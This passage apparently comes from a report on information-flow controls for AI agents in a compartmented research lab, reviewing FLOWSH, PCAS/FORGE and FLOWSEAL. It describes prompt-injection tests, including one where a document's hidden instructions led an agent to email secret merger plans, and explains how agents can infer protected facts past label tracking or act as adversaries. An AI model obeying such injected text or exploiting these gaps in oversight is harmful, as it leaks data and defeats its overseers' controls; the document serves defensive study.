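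Researchers are also trying to label a model's output more precisely. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that identifies which messages influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone, which may give it a lower label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries from each source. These estimates resemble Denning and Morgenstern's INFER measure and would probably be as hard to calculate.

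Research agents do much of their work by running commands, which can open many files at once. Kim and colleagues built a system for this, also called FLOWSH. Each command's output gets the combined label of the agent's context, any labelled data passed to the command, every file the command opens and every network address it contacts. The system stores labels with the files, so an agent can't remove a label by saving its work and starting a new session. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until they pass the policy check or the user approves them, and it checks network requests before sending them because they can't be undone afterward.

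FLOWSH sometimes labels results too high. It counts a file as read even if a command only opens it. It also ignores the order of events, so reading a file can raise the label of a file the command wrote earlier. If the coordinating agent searched the files in both its compartments for a word, the results would carry both labels even if every match came from Data.

Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox, a restricted environment that required approval for any action it couldn't guarantee was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. No attack succeeded in 19 prompt-injection cases, even when the researchers let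 the attacker fully control the model's output after the injection. For a laboratory, the fall in approvals may matter more than the lost tasks, because reviewers with fewer requests can examine each one properly.

### Enforcement with a dependency graph

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, a system that records how every message, tool call and result depends on earlier ones, including those of other agents. An administrator writes rules about these dependencies in a simple logical language. Before an agent acts, a separate program traces everything the action depends on and blocks the action if it breaks a rule.

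PCAS is best known for raising policy compliance from 48% to 93%. The researchers measured this on six customer-service tasks chosen because they tend to provoke violations, with 90 trials for each setup. The rules covered matters such as when an airline may cancel a booking, so the result shows how well PCAS enforces business rules, not how well it keeps secrets. PCAS allowed no violations in these trials, and the remaining 7% were probably tasks that failed for other reasons.

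In a separate and much smaller test that did concern secrets, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had access to files at four levels, from Unclassified to Top Secret. It read a document with hidden instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. Under each of three PCAS arrangements, it sent them in none of five trials and still completed a legitimate task every time.

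Two of those arrangements applied the Bell–LaPadula rules to the agent's clearance. With a Top Secret clearance, the agent couldn't email anyone with a lower one, whatever it had read. The third tracked what the agent had read, and blocked outside email only after it had seen both untrusted and sensitive material. Tracking is less restrictive because an agent with wide access can still write freely until it uses that access.

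Palumbo and colleagues also used AgentDojo in a later version of the work, which renamed the system FORGE. An agent with only a defensive prompt completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. A strict information-flow policy reduced the completion rate to 33.2%. A looser policy, based on where information came from, kept the rate at 62.5% and cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The choice of policy seems to matter at least as much as the software that enforces it.

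*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FLOWSEAL, a system that automates part of the release review. FLOWSEAL labels private records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share data. When necessary, it uses a separate language model, which has no access to the agent's conversation, to compare the proposed text with the protected records. In tests, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked. With FLOWSEAL, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best competing defence.

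A laboratory could use the same arrangement to check summaries against T6's files, though it would probably work less well than on the personal information in these tests. A model can search a text for a short fact such as a diagnosis, but a reader may be able to work out a training technique from a summary that never mentions it.

### Deductions from LOW inputs

Label tracking catches mixing between compartments, but not an agent's deduction of a HIGH fact from LOW inputs. When the agent in the Data compartment concluded that T6 had probably trained model M31 with less than half the usual computing, it used three tables that all compartments share and the figures for its own projects. The combined label of those inputs is Data, so the system applies its rule correctly if it lets every researcher in the Data compartment read a report containing the conclusion.

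The label depends on how an agent reached a conclusion, not on what the conclusion reveals. The same sentence would carry the Architecture label if the coordinating agent had written it after reading T6's files.

Applied strictly, the Basic Security Principle would have prevented the inference about M31. Jobs from all three compartments affect the job schedule, so the schedule should carry all three labels, and so should the ledger's totals and the evaluation results. The Data agent could then read none of them. Sharing the tables in effect declassifies them, and label tracking starts only after the decision to share.

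Even strict labels wouldn't cover what a model learned in training. The agent's estimate of how much computing M31 would normally need may come partly from published research, which has no label. If the laboratory had trained the model on Architecture files, the principle would require the Architecture label on everything the model wrote, regardless of what it read in that session.

A laboratory can write extra rules, but only for combinations of information that it has already identified. With a system like PCAS, a rule could block any report that depends on both the evaluation results and the job schedule until someone has reviewed it. The rule would apply even if one agent read the results, another read the schedule and a third wrote the report, because the system tracks these dependencies in a graph. But the rule controls only what the agents send, so it gives little protection if an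 agent is the adversary.
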